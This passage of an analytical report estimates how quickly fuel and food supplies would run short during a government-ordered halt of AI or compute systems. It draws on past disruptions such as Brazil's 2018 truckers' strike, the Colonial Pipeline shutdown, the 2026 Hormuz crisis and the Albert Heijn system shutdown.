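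The figure for cars may be too pessimistic. McKinnon assumed that each car fills up about once a week. If filling stations ran dry after three and a half days, only the cars due to refuel in the next day and a half, about 21% of the total, would be without fuel on day 5. Half would be without fuel on day 7. A newspaper article from November 2004, *Haulier strike could halt UK, says report*, also said that half the cars would be off the road by the end of the week.

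But panic buying would make the fuel run out much sooner. A car that uses 4.1 litres a day and is filled weekly has room in its tank, on average, for about 14 litres, or three and a half days' worth. If every driver topped up on the same day, they would buy roughly all the fuel in the country's filling stations, even if they drove no more than usual. Drivers rushed to fill up in Britain in 2000 and 2021, and in Australia in 2026.

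In 2006 the American Trucking Associations, a US industry lobby group, published a similar timeline, *When Trucks Stop, America Stops*. It predicted that hospitals would run out of basic supplies such as syringes within hours and that food shortages would begin within a day. By the second or third day, filling stations would have no fuel and large shops would have sold out of essentials such as bottled water. Hospitals would start to run out of oxygen within a week, and clean water would start to run out within two weeks because treatment plants need deliveries of chemicals. This timeline is faster than McKinnon's partly because it takes hoarding into account.

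The British study predicted that shops would start rationing food within three days. David Southwell of the British Retail Consortium, the shops' trade body, called this wrong and "a panic-mongering suggestion", and said that retailers had dealt with temporary disruption before. They had, but many trucks had kept running, so those disruptions did not test McKinnon's scenario. Retailers also have good reason to discourage talk of rationing, since it can set off panic buying. The consortium itself later named truck drivers as a main weak point in the food supply, in evidence to a government inquiry on pandemic flu.

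### The Brazilian truckers' strike of 2018

Brazil came close to a complete truck stoppage in May 2018, when drivers protesting diesel prices blocked highways across the country. The strike began on 21 May and lasted ten days, according to Panoramas' *Trucker's Strike Highlights Political Instability in Brazil* (2018). Below, day 1 is 21 May.

Fuel ran short first. On the morning of day 3, 40% of buses in Rio de Janeiro were idle for lack of it, Congresso em Foco reported. On day 4, 90% of the city's filling stations were short of fuel, according to a newspaper article in the Ministry of Mines and Energy's daily press digest, *Destaques dos Principais Jornais* (2018). On day 5, most stations in large cities had none, according to BuzzFeed News' *Brazil's Truckers Are On Strike And It's Getting Pretty Intense*. The last stations in Rio and Greater São Paulo ran out early in the afternoon of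 day 6.

Brasília's airport provides a rare measurement of the retained share. It normally received 20 fuel trucks a day, but from day 2 to day 4 it received only nine in total, or 15% of the usual 60. Six trucks arrived under police escort on day 6, after the airport had been without fuel for 30 hours, so it must have run out on the morning of day 5, about three days after deliveries fell. Assuming normal demand, it must have started with 3 × (1 − 0.15), or about 2.6 days of cover.

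The airport's tanks could hold about twice that. The six trucks brought 6% of the airport's reserves, according to the Ministério de Minas e Energia, so full reserves would be about 100 truckloads, or five days' supply. Either the tanks were only half full when the strike began or some of the fuel was unusable. An estimate based on tank size would have been too optimistic by several days.

Food shortages varied more. By day 4, fresh meat and fruit were becoming scarce and the supermarket chain Carrefour was limiting purchases, according to Bloomberg's *Brazil Strike Mires Economy as Temer Fails to Placate Truckers* (2018). Some of its stores limited customers to five of each item. At São Paulo's main wholesale market, potato prices had risen by an average of 95%. But supermarkets in southern Brazil said they usually had up to 15 days' stock of dry groceries and cleaning products. On day 6,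 supermarkets were still rationing fruit, according to Valley News (2018). None of these reports describes a city that had run out of most groceries.

The damage on farms took longer to appear but would have outlasted the strike. By day 9, slaughterhouses in the southern state of Paraná had stopped work and feed mills had only enough stock to last until the weekend, according to *Impactos da paralisação de caminhões no Paraná* (2018) by the farm federation Sistema FAEP. The federation also cited an industry estimate that nearly 70 million birds had died across Brazil. Farmers needed weeks to raise new chickens, while trucks could refill a supermarket within days of the roads reopening.

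Medicine ran short even though the strikers said they were letting it through. On day 4, A Gazeta do Acre (2018) reported their promise and a warning from private hospitals that stocks were falling substantially. Hospitals in Santa Catarina state had already cancelled non-urgent surgery because medicines, food and other materials were not arriving regularly. Hospitals in São Paulo state had at most three days of oxygen in reserve. By day 6, dialysis clinics in Rio had cut sessions from four hours to two for lack of supplies.

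Some hospitals coped better. In *Impacto da greve dos caminhoneiros na gestão de risco*, Barra, Silva and Silveira (2020) studied one in Minas Gerais that maintained its services, and credited its contingency plan and the information it shared with partner organisations. An exemption for medical trucks cannot prevent a blood shortage if donors stay at home. Agência Estadual de Notícias (2018) reported that on day 8 Paraná could still deliver blood to hospitals, but that donations in the state capital had fallen from about 120 bags a day to 80 at most.

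| | McKinnon's prediction | American Trucking Associations' prediction | Brazil in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel | Filling stations dry in 3–4 days | Filling stations dry in 2–3 days | Filling stations in large cities dry on days 4–6 |
| Food | Fresh food gone almost at once, most groceries by day 5 | Shortages within a day, some essentials gone in 2–3 days | Fresh food scarce by day 4, dry groceries stocked for up to 15 days |
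| Hospitals | Non-urgent surgery stops within a day | Basic supplies gone within hours, oxygen running out within a week | Some surgery cancelled by day 4, dialysis sessions halved in Rio by day 6 |

McKinnon's estimate for fuel was about right. Brazilian filling stations lasted slightly longer, probably because the blockades took time to build up and some tankers got through, even though drivers rushed to fill up. His estimate for groceries was too pessimistic for Brazil, where shops held more dry food than he assumed for Britain. The American timeline put hospital shortages too early, though some medical supplies were still arriving in Brazil.

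The strike also helps to settle the argument about rationing. By day 4, shops were limiting how much each customer could buy, which is close to McKinnon's prediction and sooner than the British Retail Consortium's objection would suggest. However, the shops set these limits themselves, and they were much milder than the national rationing Southwell seems to have had in mind.

### Why an AI halt is not a truck stoppage

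In an AI halt, the drivers, vehicles and goods would still be there, but companies would be slower and less accurate at deciding what to send where. The retained share would therefore fall, though not necessarily to zero.

The retailer in the earlier example, which runs all its warehouse software in the cloud, would still ship at least 85% of its normal volume in a machine-learning halt. At 85%, a product with three days of cover would last 20 days at normal demand, but only 4.6 days if demand rose by half. In a compute halt, the retailer would ship only 20% to 33% of its normal volume, and the product would last about four days even at normal demand. The first week would then look rather like the strike in Brazil for this retailer.

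Losses at different stages do not necessarily add together. If a warehouse can ship 90% of the normal amount and the trucks can carry 95%, the shops receive 90%, because the trucks have enough room for everything the warehouse sends. The main exception is poor ordering, which can fill the trucks with the wrong goods.

The pandemic showed how much it matters that drivers keep working. McKinnon had warned that a severe outbreak could cause a collapse if too many drivers fell ill. He explained in *The Impact of Covid-19 on the Road Freight Sector* (2020) that this had not happened in Britain partly because far fewer drivers were affected than in his worst case. The government also raised the daily driving limit from 10 hours to 11 and lifted night curfews on supermarket deliveries. An extra hour would more than make up for the time most fleets would lose without routing software. Shelves emptied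 in March 2020 mainly because people were buying more.

Deliveries could also recover during the halt as staff learned to work without the software. Suppose half of normal deliveries arrive on the first day and the share rises by ten percentage points a day until it reaches 100%. The total shortfall is 0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1, or 1.5 days of normal sales, so a shop with three days of cover would never run out. If demand were 50% above normal from the start, the same shop would run out on the fourth day.

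## Fuel supply

Fuel ran short before most food and medicine in the Brazilian strike, and nearly every truck that carries food and medicine needs diesel. But the fuel supply chain depends less on machine learning than a supermarket does. A filling station sells three or four products instead of thousands, and its manager can check the stock with a dipstick. Past fuel crises suggest that an AI halt would threaten supplies mainly by stopping the software that records whose fuel is where, or by prompting drivers to fill up all at once.

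### From the refinery to the pump

A refinery separates crude oil into parts and blends them into petrol, diesel and jet fuel. A control system keeps temperatures and pressures at the levels operators choose, mostly by fixed rules. Planners decide what to make each week with linear programming, a kind of classical optimisation that refineries adopted in the 1950s. Refineries use learned models for smaller tasks, such as estimating a fuel's quality between laboratory tests or predicting which pump will fail. Staff could replace these models with more frequent tests and inspections. A few plants also use learned systems to run equipment. The Japanese refiner ENEOS has let one run a crude distillation unit, which operators would have to control themselves during a machine-learning halt.

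The fuel then travels by pipeline or ship to a storage terminal. Pipeline controllers start pumps and open valves from a control room. Different fuels follow one another through the same pipe. On the Colonial Pipeline in the United States, petrol moves at about four miles an hour and takes 18 to 21 days to get from Texas to New Jersey (Tang 2021, *Colonial Pipeline Moves Products at Normal Levels*). Shippers, the companies that send the fuel, often book it through to New Jersey and choose a nearer destination later. This lets them correct a poor forecast while the fuel is moving, as long as the booking system works.

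Terminals and airports hold only a few days' supply. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote in its *National Critical Functions Assessment* (2021) that suppliers usually replenish petrol stocks every five to six days, and that airports keep enough jet fuel for three to five days. When a tanker driver arrives at a terminal, a computer checks that the driver's company may take the fuel, measures the load and issues a ticket.

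A gauge in a filling station's underground tank typically reports the fuel level to the supplier. Software forecasts when the tank will run dry, sometimes with a learned model, and a classical solver schedules the tanker. On British figures from 2004, a station might sell 13,000 litres a day from a tank that holds 52,000, so a half-full tank lasts two days. If sales are 10% higher than forecast, the station runs dry about four hours early. A dispatcher who lost the forecasting model could compensate by sending each tanker half a day sooner.

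| Stage | Typical stock | Physical control | Commercial software | Learned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refinery | Days to weeks | Plant control system | Production plans | Quality estimates, maintenance |
| Pipeline | Up to three weeks in transit | Control room, pumps, valves | Bookings, schedules, tickets | Some leak detection |
| Terminal | Five to six days | Pumps, meters, safety cut-offs | Allocations, loading tickets | Demand forecasts |
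| Tanker | Hours | Driver | Delivery schedule | Travel times |
| Filling station | Two days if half full | Pumps, tank gauges | Orders, card payments | Sales forecasts |

Physical control systems usually run on machines at the site or in the company's own control room, so many could keep running even during a compute halt. The commercial software is more likely to run in a data centre. Both would keep running during a machine-learning halt.

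### Why Colonial stopped its own pipeline

The Colonial Pipeline carries about 100 million gallons of fuel a day, or 45% of what the US East Coast uses. On the morning of 7 May 2021, a control-room supervisor shut it down after staff discovered a ransomware attack on the company's business computers. The whole system had stopped only once before, for a couple of hours at the start of 2000, when people feared that computers would mishandle the date.

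Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, explained the shutdown under oath in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *Threats to Critical Infrastructure* (2022). Nobody knew whether the attackers had also reached the computers that run the pumps and valves, and Blount said that even a 1% chance justified stopping the pipeline. A month later, investigators had found no evidence that the attackers had reached those computers. CNN reported at the time, citing sources inside the company, that Colonial had instead stopped the pipeline because it could not bill its customers.

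Both may have played a part, but Colonial Pipeline could still move some fuel without its commercial software. The attack took down the systems for booking, scheduling and tracking stock, so staff ran some of the smaller lines by hand and followed the last schedule they had. By the evening of 11 May, they had delivered about 967,000 barrels, according to the company's *Media Statement Update*. The pipeline normally moves 2.5 million barrels a day, so this was about 9% of the normal volume for those four and a half days. The shutdown lasted five and a half days, though most accounts round it to six.

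Blount said the operations team had considered running the whole pipeline by hand but decided repairing the computers would be quicker. Many of the people who once ran it manually had retired. The federal pipeline regulator later alleged that Colonial had not tested its communication plan for manual operation, according to Vinson & Elkins' *PHMSA Suggests Operators Should Be Prepared to Operate Sophisticated Pipelines Manually*. Colonial settled the case in 2023 for $948,400 without admitting or denying the allegations.

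The same caution could stop pipelines in an AI halt. A government might order the halt because an AI was attacking computer networks, or because it feared such an attack. A pipeline company that could not rule out an intrusion into its control systems might then shut down, as Colonial did, even if the order did not apply to any of its software.

### How the filling stations ran dry

Drivers noticed little for the first three days, counting 7 May as day 1. On day 4, some terminals in the Southeast ran out of fuel, and by day 5 the region's filling stations were selling two or three times as much as usual. The table combines counts from Fortune (2021), WHDH, The Center Square's *More than 15,600 gas stations on east coast out of fuel*, Hart Energy, and DTN's *Truckers Shift to Overdrive During Colonial Pipeline Outage* (2021), plus a widely reported figure for 18 May.

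| Date | Day | Stations without fuel | State of the pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 May | 5 | More than 1,000 | Main lines stopped, some small lines running by hand |
| 12 May, just after midnight | 6 | Nearly 1,800 | Restart began at 5pm that day |
| 13 May | 7 | More than 15,600 | Deliveries under way to all markets |
| 15 May | 9 | 13,450 | Shippers could change destinations again |
| 16 May | 10 | 12,405 | Still catching up |
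| 18 May | 12 | About 10,600 | Normal flow since the previous day |
| 19 May | 13 | About 8,700 | Normal flow |

The number of stations without fuel peaked above 16,000, or roughly one in nine American stations. Most of these stations therefore ran dry just before or just after the restart. The increase between 12 and 13 May was probably smaller than it appears, because the earlier count covered only southeastern states and the later ones relied partly on drivers' reports of empty pumps.

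The region still had plenty of petrol, but it was in the wrong place and drivers all wanted it at once. The states from Virginia to Florida, plus West Virginia, had started May with 23.8 million barrels, 9% less than the five-year average, as Hydrocarbon Engineering (2021) reported from government data. That is very roughly two weeks of normal use, though some of it was inside pipes. S&P Global gave the example of 30 million cars going from half full to 90% full, which would take 4 million barrels out of station tanks, about four times what Colonial had delivered by 11 May.

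DTN, which tracks how much fuel tankers load at terminals, blames panic buying for most of the empty stations. The time-to-shortage formula mostly supports this. At the worst point, tankers in these states loaded 25% less petrol than a week earlier. With normal demand, a half-full station losing a quarter of its deliveries would have lasted 2 ÷ (1 − 0.75), or eight days, longer than the shutdown. With demand at 2.5 times normal, it would have lasted 2 ÷ (2.5 − 0.75), or about 27 hours. But the 25% is an average, and some places did run out of fuel. In Raleigh, North Carolina, loading almost stopped on 12 May, so stations there would have run dry within days even without panic buying.

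Shortages varied widely by place. On the morning of 12 May, about 25% of stations in North Carolina had no petrol, compared with 15% in Georgia and 3% in Tennessee. Washington, D.C., was worst hit, with 87% of stations out on 14 May, according to BOE Report (2021). Ports helped because ships could deliver fuel there. In Charleston, South Carolina, tanker trucks loaded more than twice the normal amount and drove it inland. CISA had warned that Nashville had no source of supply other than Colonial, because a closed river lock was limiting barges, but Tennessee did better than expected, partly because trucks brought fuel from Illinois and Kentucky. People panicked even in southern Florida, which gets no fuel from Colonial.

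Chains that owned their tankers kept their stations better supplied than chains that hired them, because drivers were scarce and many had to travel hundreds of miles to a terminal that still had fuel. Some stations tried limiting each customer to 10 gallons or $30, which caused anger and confusion.

### Why recovery took more than a week

Fuel was flowing to every market within a day of the restart, but a week after the restart the number of stations without fuel was still more than half its peak. In North Carolina, 47% of stations still had no fuel on 18 May, according to ABC11's *Fuel outages at NC gas stations continue to fall* (2021).

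Part of the delay came from the commercial software. Although the pipeline was running again, Colonial could not accept changes to bookings until the evening of 15 May, even by phone or email. Shippers could not redirect their fuel, and they feared that hundreds of thousands of barrels would go to New Jersey, as originally booked, while terminals in the Southeast had none.

Tankers then had to refill thousands of stations. Drivers worked through the weekend. In the states from Virginia to Florida, they loaded only 10% less fuel on Sunday than on a weekday, compared with a usual drop of 20% to 25%. Demand also fell. On 15 May Americans bought nearly 15% less petrol than a week earlier, because so many had full tanks.

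On 18 May the booking system failed again for several hours. This time the pipeline kept running, Colonial took orders by phone, and fuel prices hardly moved. The short failure is a better guide than the shutdown to a compute halt that starts with good schedules in place, but it does not show what would happen once those schedules went out of date.

### Three crises in which fuel was available

In September 2000, British farmers and truck drivers protesting against fuel tax blockaded refineries and storage terminals. The protests began around the 8th and most had ended by the 14th. The sites had fuel, but few tankers left them. Barnes (2026), in *How ready is Britain for fuel shortages?*, recalls that stations ran dry within days, panic buying stripped supermarket shelves, the health service went onto an emergency footing and some schools closed. Like the Brazilian strike, the protests disrupted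 delivery, which a machine-learning halt would hardly affect.

Britain's shortage in autumn 2021 is a better comparison, because most deliveries continued. On 23 September, news broke that the oil company BP was closing a few stations because it lacked tanker drivers. Queues formed the next day. On 26 September the Petrol Retailers Association said that as many as two-thirds of its nearly 5,500 independent stations had no fuel. Soldiers began driving tankers on 4 October, eleven days after the news.

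The formula can estimate how much more people were trying to buy. Rearranged, it gives the demand multiplier as

*m* = *r* + *C* ÷ *T*

If deliveries were normal (*r* = 1) and a half-full station with enough fuel for two days of normal sales ran out in two to three days, demand was between 1.7 and 2 times normal. If only 95% of deliveries arrived, this estimate falls by 0.05. The missing deliveries were too few to empty the pumps so quickly. Motorists had filled up because they heard about a shortage of tanker drivers. News of an AI halt might cause a smaller rush, since fewer people would connect AI with petrol.

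Australia's fuel crisis in March 2026 began with a real threat to imports. The United States and Israel attacked Iran at the end of February, and Iran effectively closed the Strait of Hormuz, which normally carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Wilkes (2026) reported in *What happens when Australia's 36-day petrol supply runs out?* that stations in regional Australia were rationing petrol by 13 March. The country had 36 days of petrol and 32 of diesel, and the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, said there was enough fuel in total. Hundreds of stations ran out that month while officials said import volumes were unchanged.

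The official figure also includes fuel on ships still heading for Australia, as Lurion De Mello, a finance lecturer at Macquarie University, explained to Wilkes. That fuel can't help a farmer whose nearest station is empty today. The government relaxed its fuel standards for 60 days so that refineries could sell fuel domestically that they would otherwise export. This added about 100 million litres a month, or two days of national supply. That increase of about 7% would make up for a small loss of imports, but not for drivers buying 50% more fuel than usual.

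### What public reserves can do

Public reserves protect a country against a long loss of imports. Members of the International Energy Agency (IEA), a group of mostly wealthy oil-importing countries, must hold stocks equal to 90 days of net imports, though Australia does not meet this rule. A 2009 EU directive requires member states to hold 90 days of net imports or 61 days of consumption, whichever is larger. If a country that imports all its fuel has 90 days in reserve and loses a fifth of its imports, its reserve can fill the gap for 450 days (90 ÷ 0.2).

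But the filling stations in that country may still have only two days of cover. Reserves are stored upstream of the tankers and stations that usually fail first, and releasing them does not provide more drivers. Reserves may also be held as crude oil, which has to be refined before it can be used. The United States keeps its main reserve as crude, in caverns near the Gulf Coast. In May 2021 that crude was at the supply end of the pipeline that had shut down, where refineries were already cutting output because they could not ship their fuel. Australia has only two refineries left, which supply less than a fifth of its liquid fuel. De Mello estimates that it could take 30 to 40 days to ship crude to Singapore, refine it and bring the fuel back.

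A model withdrawal or a machine-learning halt would barely reduce imports, so a country would have little reason to open its reserves. In a compute halt, ports might process fewer ships, and reserves could help after the first week or two. To deliver that fuel, someone would still have to schedule the pipeline, authorise the loading and send out the tankers.

On 11 March 2026, IEA members agreed to release 400 million barrels of oil, the largest emergency release ever. The world uses roughly 100 million barrels a day, and a fifth of that normally passed through the Strait of Hormuz, so the release would replace the strait's whole flow for about 20 days. It could last longer because some oil was still getting out of the Gulf.

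### The Hormuz crisis in December 2026

The strait had still not returned to normal nine months later. The two sides reached a deal in June, but the ceasefire broke down and Iran resumed attacking ships. Traffic almost stopped on 14 August (Saul, Stewart and Ali, *Hormuz traffic slows further after US threatens more economic pressure on Iran*, 2026). In September, after the US Navy had cleared mines and begun protecting ships, oil and gas shipments reached their highest level in six months, according to a US commander (The Straits Times, *Hormuz oil shipments hit 6-month high, US commander says*, 2026). Gulf producers exported 13.9 million barrels of crude a day that month, more than three-quarters of the pre-war level, according to IEA figures (EconoTimes, *Severe Hormuz Shipping Threat Tests Gulf Oil Export Recovery*, 2026).

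Ship counts look much worse than those exports. In mid-November, Schuler's *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles* (2026) put traffic about 65% below pre-war levels. On 3 December, EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026) reported that visible crossings had fallen to about eight a day, 6% of the pre-war average of 138. That figure includes only ships broadcasting their position, and many switch off their transponders to avoid attack. According to Strategic Energy Map's *Strait of Hormuz* (2026), satellite tracking in early October had shown tanker traffic down 99%, while another estimate put crude exports through the strait only about 40% below normal. The December count is therefore a bad sign, but it does not mean that 94% of the oil had stopped.

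It is unclear how much of the 400 million barrels countries had replaced by December. They had little chance to rebuild their reserves while exports were still disrupted and prices were high. If the country in the earlier example had drawn its reserve down from 90 days to 70, it could cover the same loss of imports for 350 days instead of 450. This would make little difference in the first week of an AI halt, when the fuel in station tanks matters more. However, drivers who had queued for petrol in March might be quicker to queue again.

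### Who gets fuel first

When stations run out of fuel, a government has to keep some for people who cannot wait. Britain's National Emergency Plan for Fuel includes priority for emergency vehicles, limits on purchases and the release of reserves. Only a summary is public, and Barnes reported in March 2026 that the government was reviewing the plan. Nick Butler, a former adviser to Prime Minister Gordon Brown, told Barnes that the health service, schools and food supply should come first. Anyone carrying out the halt would also need priority.

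Ambulances and police cars often use ordinary stations, so officials can reserve some stations or pumps for them. Many food trucks fill up from a tank at their depot or at a truck stop, and the government would have to direct tankers there. Backup generators have their own tanks. A generator that burns 200 litres an hour from a full 10,000-litre tank needs a delivery after 50 hours. Most AI halts would leave the electricity grid on, so generator deliveries could wait, but they would become urgent if a last-resort measure cut the power.

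Governments can also ration what everyone else buys. In March 2026, according to DW's *How countries are tackling the global energy crisis* (2026), Slovenia limited private drivers to 50 litres a week and businesses and farmers to 200, while Sri Lanka allowed private motorists 15 litres a week. A car that uses 4.1 litres a day, the British figure given earlier, needs about 29 litres a week. Slovenia's limit would not restrict ordinary driving and would mainly prevent hoarding, but Sri Lanka's would cut ordinary driving by almost half. Myanmar let cars with odd and even number plates buy fuel on alternate days, which shortens queues but does not limit how much each driver buys.

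Sri Lanka's scheme uses QR codes, so it probably depends on a central computer that a compute halt could switch off. Similarly, a cyberattack in Iran on 26 October 2021 disabled the government cards that people use to buy subsidised fuel, and the government told them to buy without the cards. Anyone at the pump could still read number plates and check a printed list of priority vehicles if every data centre were off.

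## Food supply

Software that decides what goes where matters more for food than for fuel, because a supermarket has far more products to track and some of them spoil within days. The most useful test so far came in October 2026, when the owner of Albert Heijn, the largest supermarket chain in the Netherlands, switched off its own systems and gaps appeared on the shelves within a day.

### Stocks in warehouses, shops and kitchens

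Governments publish little about how much food is in storage. The best British figure is that supermarkets' warehouses hold about ten days' worth, according to Full Fact's *Is the UK's food supply hanging in the balance?*, which took it from a 2012 publication by the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra). The figure assumes normal demand and no new supplies, and it leaves out some smaller retailers and fresh and chilled food that warehouses send straight on. It may now be too high, since the government's *United Kingdom Food Security Report 2024* describes just-in-time supply and low stocks as the prevailing model for many food businesses.

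The best figure for household food stocks comes from a 2025 survey by the Cabinet Office, which coordinates British emergency planning. In it, 66% of people said they had enough food that keeps and needs no cooking to last their household about three days, according to *Government must engage more with households, communities and industry* by the National Audit Office (NAO), which examines public spending. Most homes have more food than that if the cooker works, as it would in most AI halts.

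The table uses those two figures for long-life food. The rest are rough estimates, because no official report gives a full breakdown.

| Type of food | In the shop | In the distribution centre | At home | Forecasts and orders it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh fruit, vegetables and bread | 1–2 days | Less than a day | 2–5 days | Daily orders, from forecasts for the next day or two |
| Chilled milk, meat and ready meals | 1–3 days | 0–2 days | 3–5 days | Daily orders, but factories start production before the orders arrive |
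| Frozen food | 5–10 days | 1–2 weeks | 1–4 weeks | A few orders a week, from forecasts for the next week or two |
| Tins, pasta, rice and other long-life food | 2–3 days for best sellers, weeks for slow sellers | About 10 days | At least 3 days in two homes out of three | A few orders a week, promotion plans, and imports booked months ahead |

If a distribution centre stops working, shops cannot get the stock inside it, and long-life food loses most of the protection it normally gives. Tinned tomatoes with three days' supply in the shop and ten in the distribution centre would last three days instead of 13, while lettuce would last about two days in either case.

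During a machine-learning halt, shops could correct a poor order for lettuce the next day. A sandwich factory buys bread and chicken before it knows the day's orders, so with poorer forecasts it would waste more or deliver less. Rice importers would hardly notice a halt of a few weeks, because the rice for those weeks is already at sea or in a warehouse. In a halt of several months, they would have to place new orders without a machine-learning forecast.

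Britain moves most of this food through a small number of distribution centres. According to Eastern Eye's *UK warned food shortages without emergency stockpiles*, its 12,284 supermarkets rely on 131 centres, about one for every 94 stores. Tesco alone sells nearly a third of the country's groceries and has around 20 centres. Tim Lang, an emeritus professor of food policy in London, called this concentration "a sitting duck" in a drone war. An AI halt would do no physical damage, but unlike a drone, it could stop all of Tesco's centres at once if they share the same software, as a chain's centres often do.

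### Albert Heijn's week without its systems

Ahold Delhaize, the company that owns Albert Heijn, shut down systems on the afternoon of Sunday 11 October 2026. Security staff appear to have seen hackers' traffic coming in through servers in the United States, Poland, Moldova and Turkey and shut systems down to stop them getting further, according to a report by the broadcaster NOS recounted in *Albert Heijn begins restocking as hack traced to foreign servers* (Gore-Langton, 2026). The Brussels Times' *'A louse in a house'* (2026) reports that the company shut down its entire digital infrastructure. Ahold Delhaize (2026) mentions only "certain systems", which is more likely to be right, because its shops stayed open throughout and most of their tills were presumably working.

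On Monday, work stopped completely at some of Albert Heijn's six Dutch distribution centres. The chain's chief executive, Margaret Versteden-van Duijn, would not say which. *Albert Heijn and sister chains abroad hit by likely cyberattack* (Gore-Langton, 2026) reported that the broadcaster RTL Z had seen an email telling suppliers that only the Zaandam centre was operating and asking them to deliver there in agreed time slots. Albert Heijn did not confirm this. *Albert Heijn annuleert alle online bestellingen na cybersecurityincident* (Transport Online, 2026) reported that the chain also cancelled all existing online orders.

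The distribution centres had plenty of food but, according to The Brussels Times, no way to work out where to send it. Daan Heijnk, who edits the Dutch trade publication Distrifood, told the newspaper that centres began supplying shops without knowing what each one needed. One shop would have shelves full of bananas and no other fruit or vegetables, and another would get red peppers but no other colour.

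Heijnk also said that shops hold no stock because everything arrives on the day. This is an exaggeration, since the shelves hold some, but it explains why the shortage came so quickly. If Zaandam was the only centre working and it handles a sixth of the usual volume, deliveries on Monday were about 17% of normal. A shop with a day and a half of vegetables would then have run out after 1.5 ÷ (1 − 0.17), or 1.8 days, which is Tuesday morning. Shops already had gaps on Monday, so they must have had less than a day's stock of some products.

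Albert Heijn began restarting systems on Tuesday, and by that afternoon several centres were operating and sending extra deliveries, but the shelves kept getting emptier for another day. On Wednesday morning, reporters from the news agency ANP found a Tilburg shop with no fresh milk and less stock than the day before, and another with no eggs (Dagblad010's *Schappen bij diverse Albert Heijns steeds leger na cyberincident* (2026)). Staff in Bergen op Zoom spread their peppers over several shelves to make the shop look fuller. An employee at Utrecht's main station said small amounts were arriving, but nobody knew in advance what they would be.

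By Wednesday Albert Heijn had restarted regular deliveries of long-life food and expected all its centres to be working that day, but fresh food would take longer, according to Nieuws.nl's *Albert Heijn* (2026). On Thursday, four days after the shutdown, the chain said that deliveries of both had fully resumed (The Brussels Times' *Albert Heijn shops resume regular services after major disruptions* (2026)). Hart van Nederland's *Nog altijd lege schappen bij Albert Heijn, maar leveringen komen op gang* (2026) reported that shoppers in several cities still could not find some vegetables, fruit and dairy products that morning. Home deliveries did not resume until Friday 23 October.

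It is unclear how much people hoarded. Gore-Langton's report from the first days includes a photograph of shelves that hoarders had cleared of pasta, but the image file appears to date from March 2020, during the pandemic. The products that ran out in October 2026 were mostly fresh ones, which people cannot store for long, and late deliveries are enough to explain those shortages. Some shoppers probably bought extra, but there is no sign of a national rush like the one before Britain's first lockdown, perhaps because other supermarkets still had food.

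### Why the shutdown is a good comparison, and where it misleads

The Albert Heijn case resembles a halt more closely than most cyberattacks do, because the company chose to switch its systems off and there is no public evidence that the hackers destroyed its data. It shut the systems down on a Sunday and had restored normal deliveries to its shops by that Thursday. Maersk had to rebuild its computers after NotPetya and needed at least ten days for the essential ones.

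Even so, the incident is comparable only to a compute halt, because the company lost its ordinary records of what each shop needed. In a machine-learning halt, the Dutch centres would still have received the shops' orders. Their estimates of how many peppers to send might have been worse, but nobody would have had to send them at random. None of the reports attributes the incident to the failure of a learned model.

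Recovery from an AI halt could be faster or slower than Albert Heijn's. The company had to search for intruders before it restarted anything, a task that Versteden-van Duijn compared to looking for a louse in every room of a house. An orderly halt would not require that search. But Albert Heijn could restart its systems as soon as it judged them safe, whereas in a halt it would need the government's permission. If the centres had stayed off for a month, the staff would have had to find a better way to work by hand.

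Ahold Delhaize's statement of 19 October confirmed that malicious actions by others had caused the suspicious activity, and said the company had found no evidence that sensitive data had been stolen. Martin (2026) noted in *Ahold Delhaize confirms 'malicious actions' behind cyber outages affecting grocery brands* that the statement did not describe the attack or say whether anyone had demanded a ransom.

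On 4 November Ahold Delhaize estimated that the incident would cost it €200 million to €250 million in sales and €75 million to €100 million in operating profit (Gore-Langton, *Cyberattack to cost Ahold Delhaize up to €250m in lost sales*, 2026). The group's sales were about €89 billion in 2024, so the estimated loss was roughly one day's sales. This total is a poor measure of how much food was missing from Dutch shelves, because it also includes the group's other chains and the online orders that Albert Heijn could not take for eleven days. The finance chief, Jolanda Poots-Bijl, told Reuters that such incidents were no longer rare (trend.at, *Hacker-Angriff kostet Ahold Millionen*, 2026).

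### How Belgian shops stayed stocked

Delhaize, the group's Belgian chain, lost its supply system on the same Sunday but had much less trouble. It based deliveries to each shop on order volumes from recent weeks, according to The Brussels Times' *Delhaize supply chain still disrupted following cyberattack* (2026). On the third day of these deliveries, a spokesperson said the chain had checked with its shops and found their shelves well stocked, although it was handling fewer online orders than usual.

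Repeating past orders is a crude method that, on the earlier arithmetic, should work for a long weekend and then gradually become less reliable. It seems to have worked for at least three days in a real supermarket chain. It needs no learned model, but it does require a list of past orders that staff can open when the main systems are off, and warehouses where people can still find and move the goods.

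Albert Heijn's Belgian shops also coped, though less well. Their usual distribution centre, across the border in Tilburg, was badly affected, so the chain brought in stock from other Dutch centres. A spokesperson, Ann Maes, told The Brussels Times that customers would barely have noticed the disruption, but the newspaper also published a photograph of empty shelves in the chain's Ghent shop, taken on the Wednesday.

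The evidence about Delhaize is also uncertain, because the only account of its shelves comes from the company. Its warehouses may have kept more of their software than the Dutch ones did. Ahold Delhaize declined to share details of its response, so it is unclear why the Dutch centres could not also repeat recent orders. If the only reason was that nobody had saved a list of those orders, the problem would be cheap to fix.

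### Other supermarkets that lost their systems

The Dutch shortage stayed mild largely because of Albert Heijn's competitors. By Tuesday, Jumbo had more customers and online orders, Lidl was sending extra stock to shops that needed it, and Aldi had bought more fruit, vegetables and dairy, according to Hart van Nederland's *Albert Heijn start systemen weer op, concurrenten merken extra drukte* (2026). Silvio Erkens, the junior minister for food security, told parliament that other chains had no comparable problems and that people did not need to worry about the food supply.

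Albert Heijn has roughly 37% of the Dutch grocery market. If its customers moved a fifth of their spending to other chains, sales at those chains would rise by 0.2 × 37 ÷ 63, or about 12%. Products with three days of stock would then last 25 days, even if the other chains ordered no more than usual. If Albert Heijn's customers moved all their spending, sales at the other chains would rise by 59% and the same products would last five days. Albert Heijn's shops kept selling what they had, so the actual rise was probably much nearer 12%.

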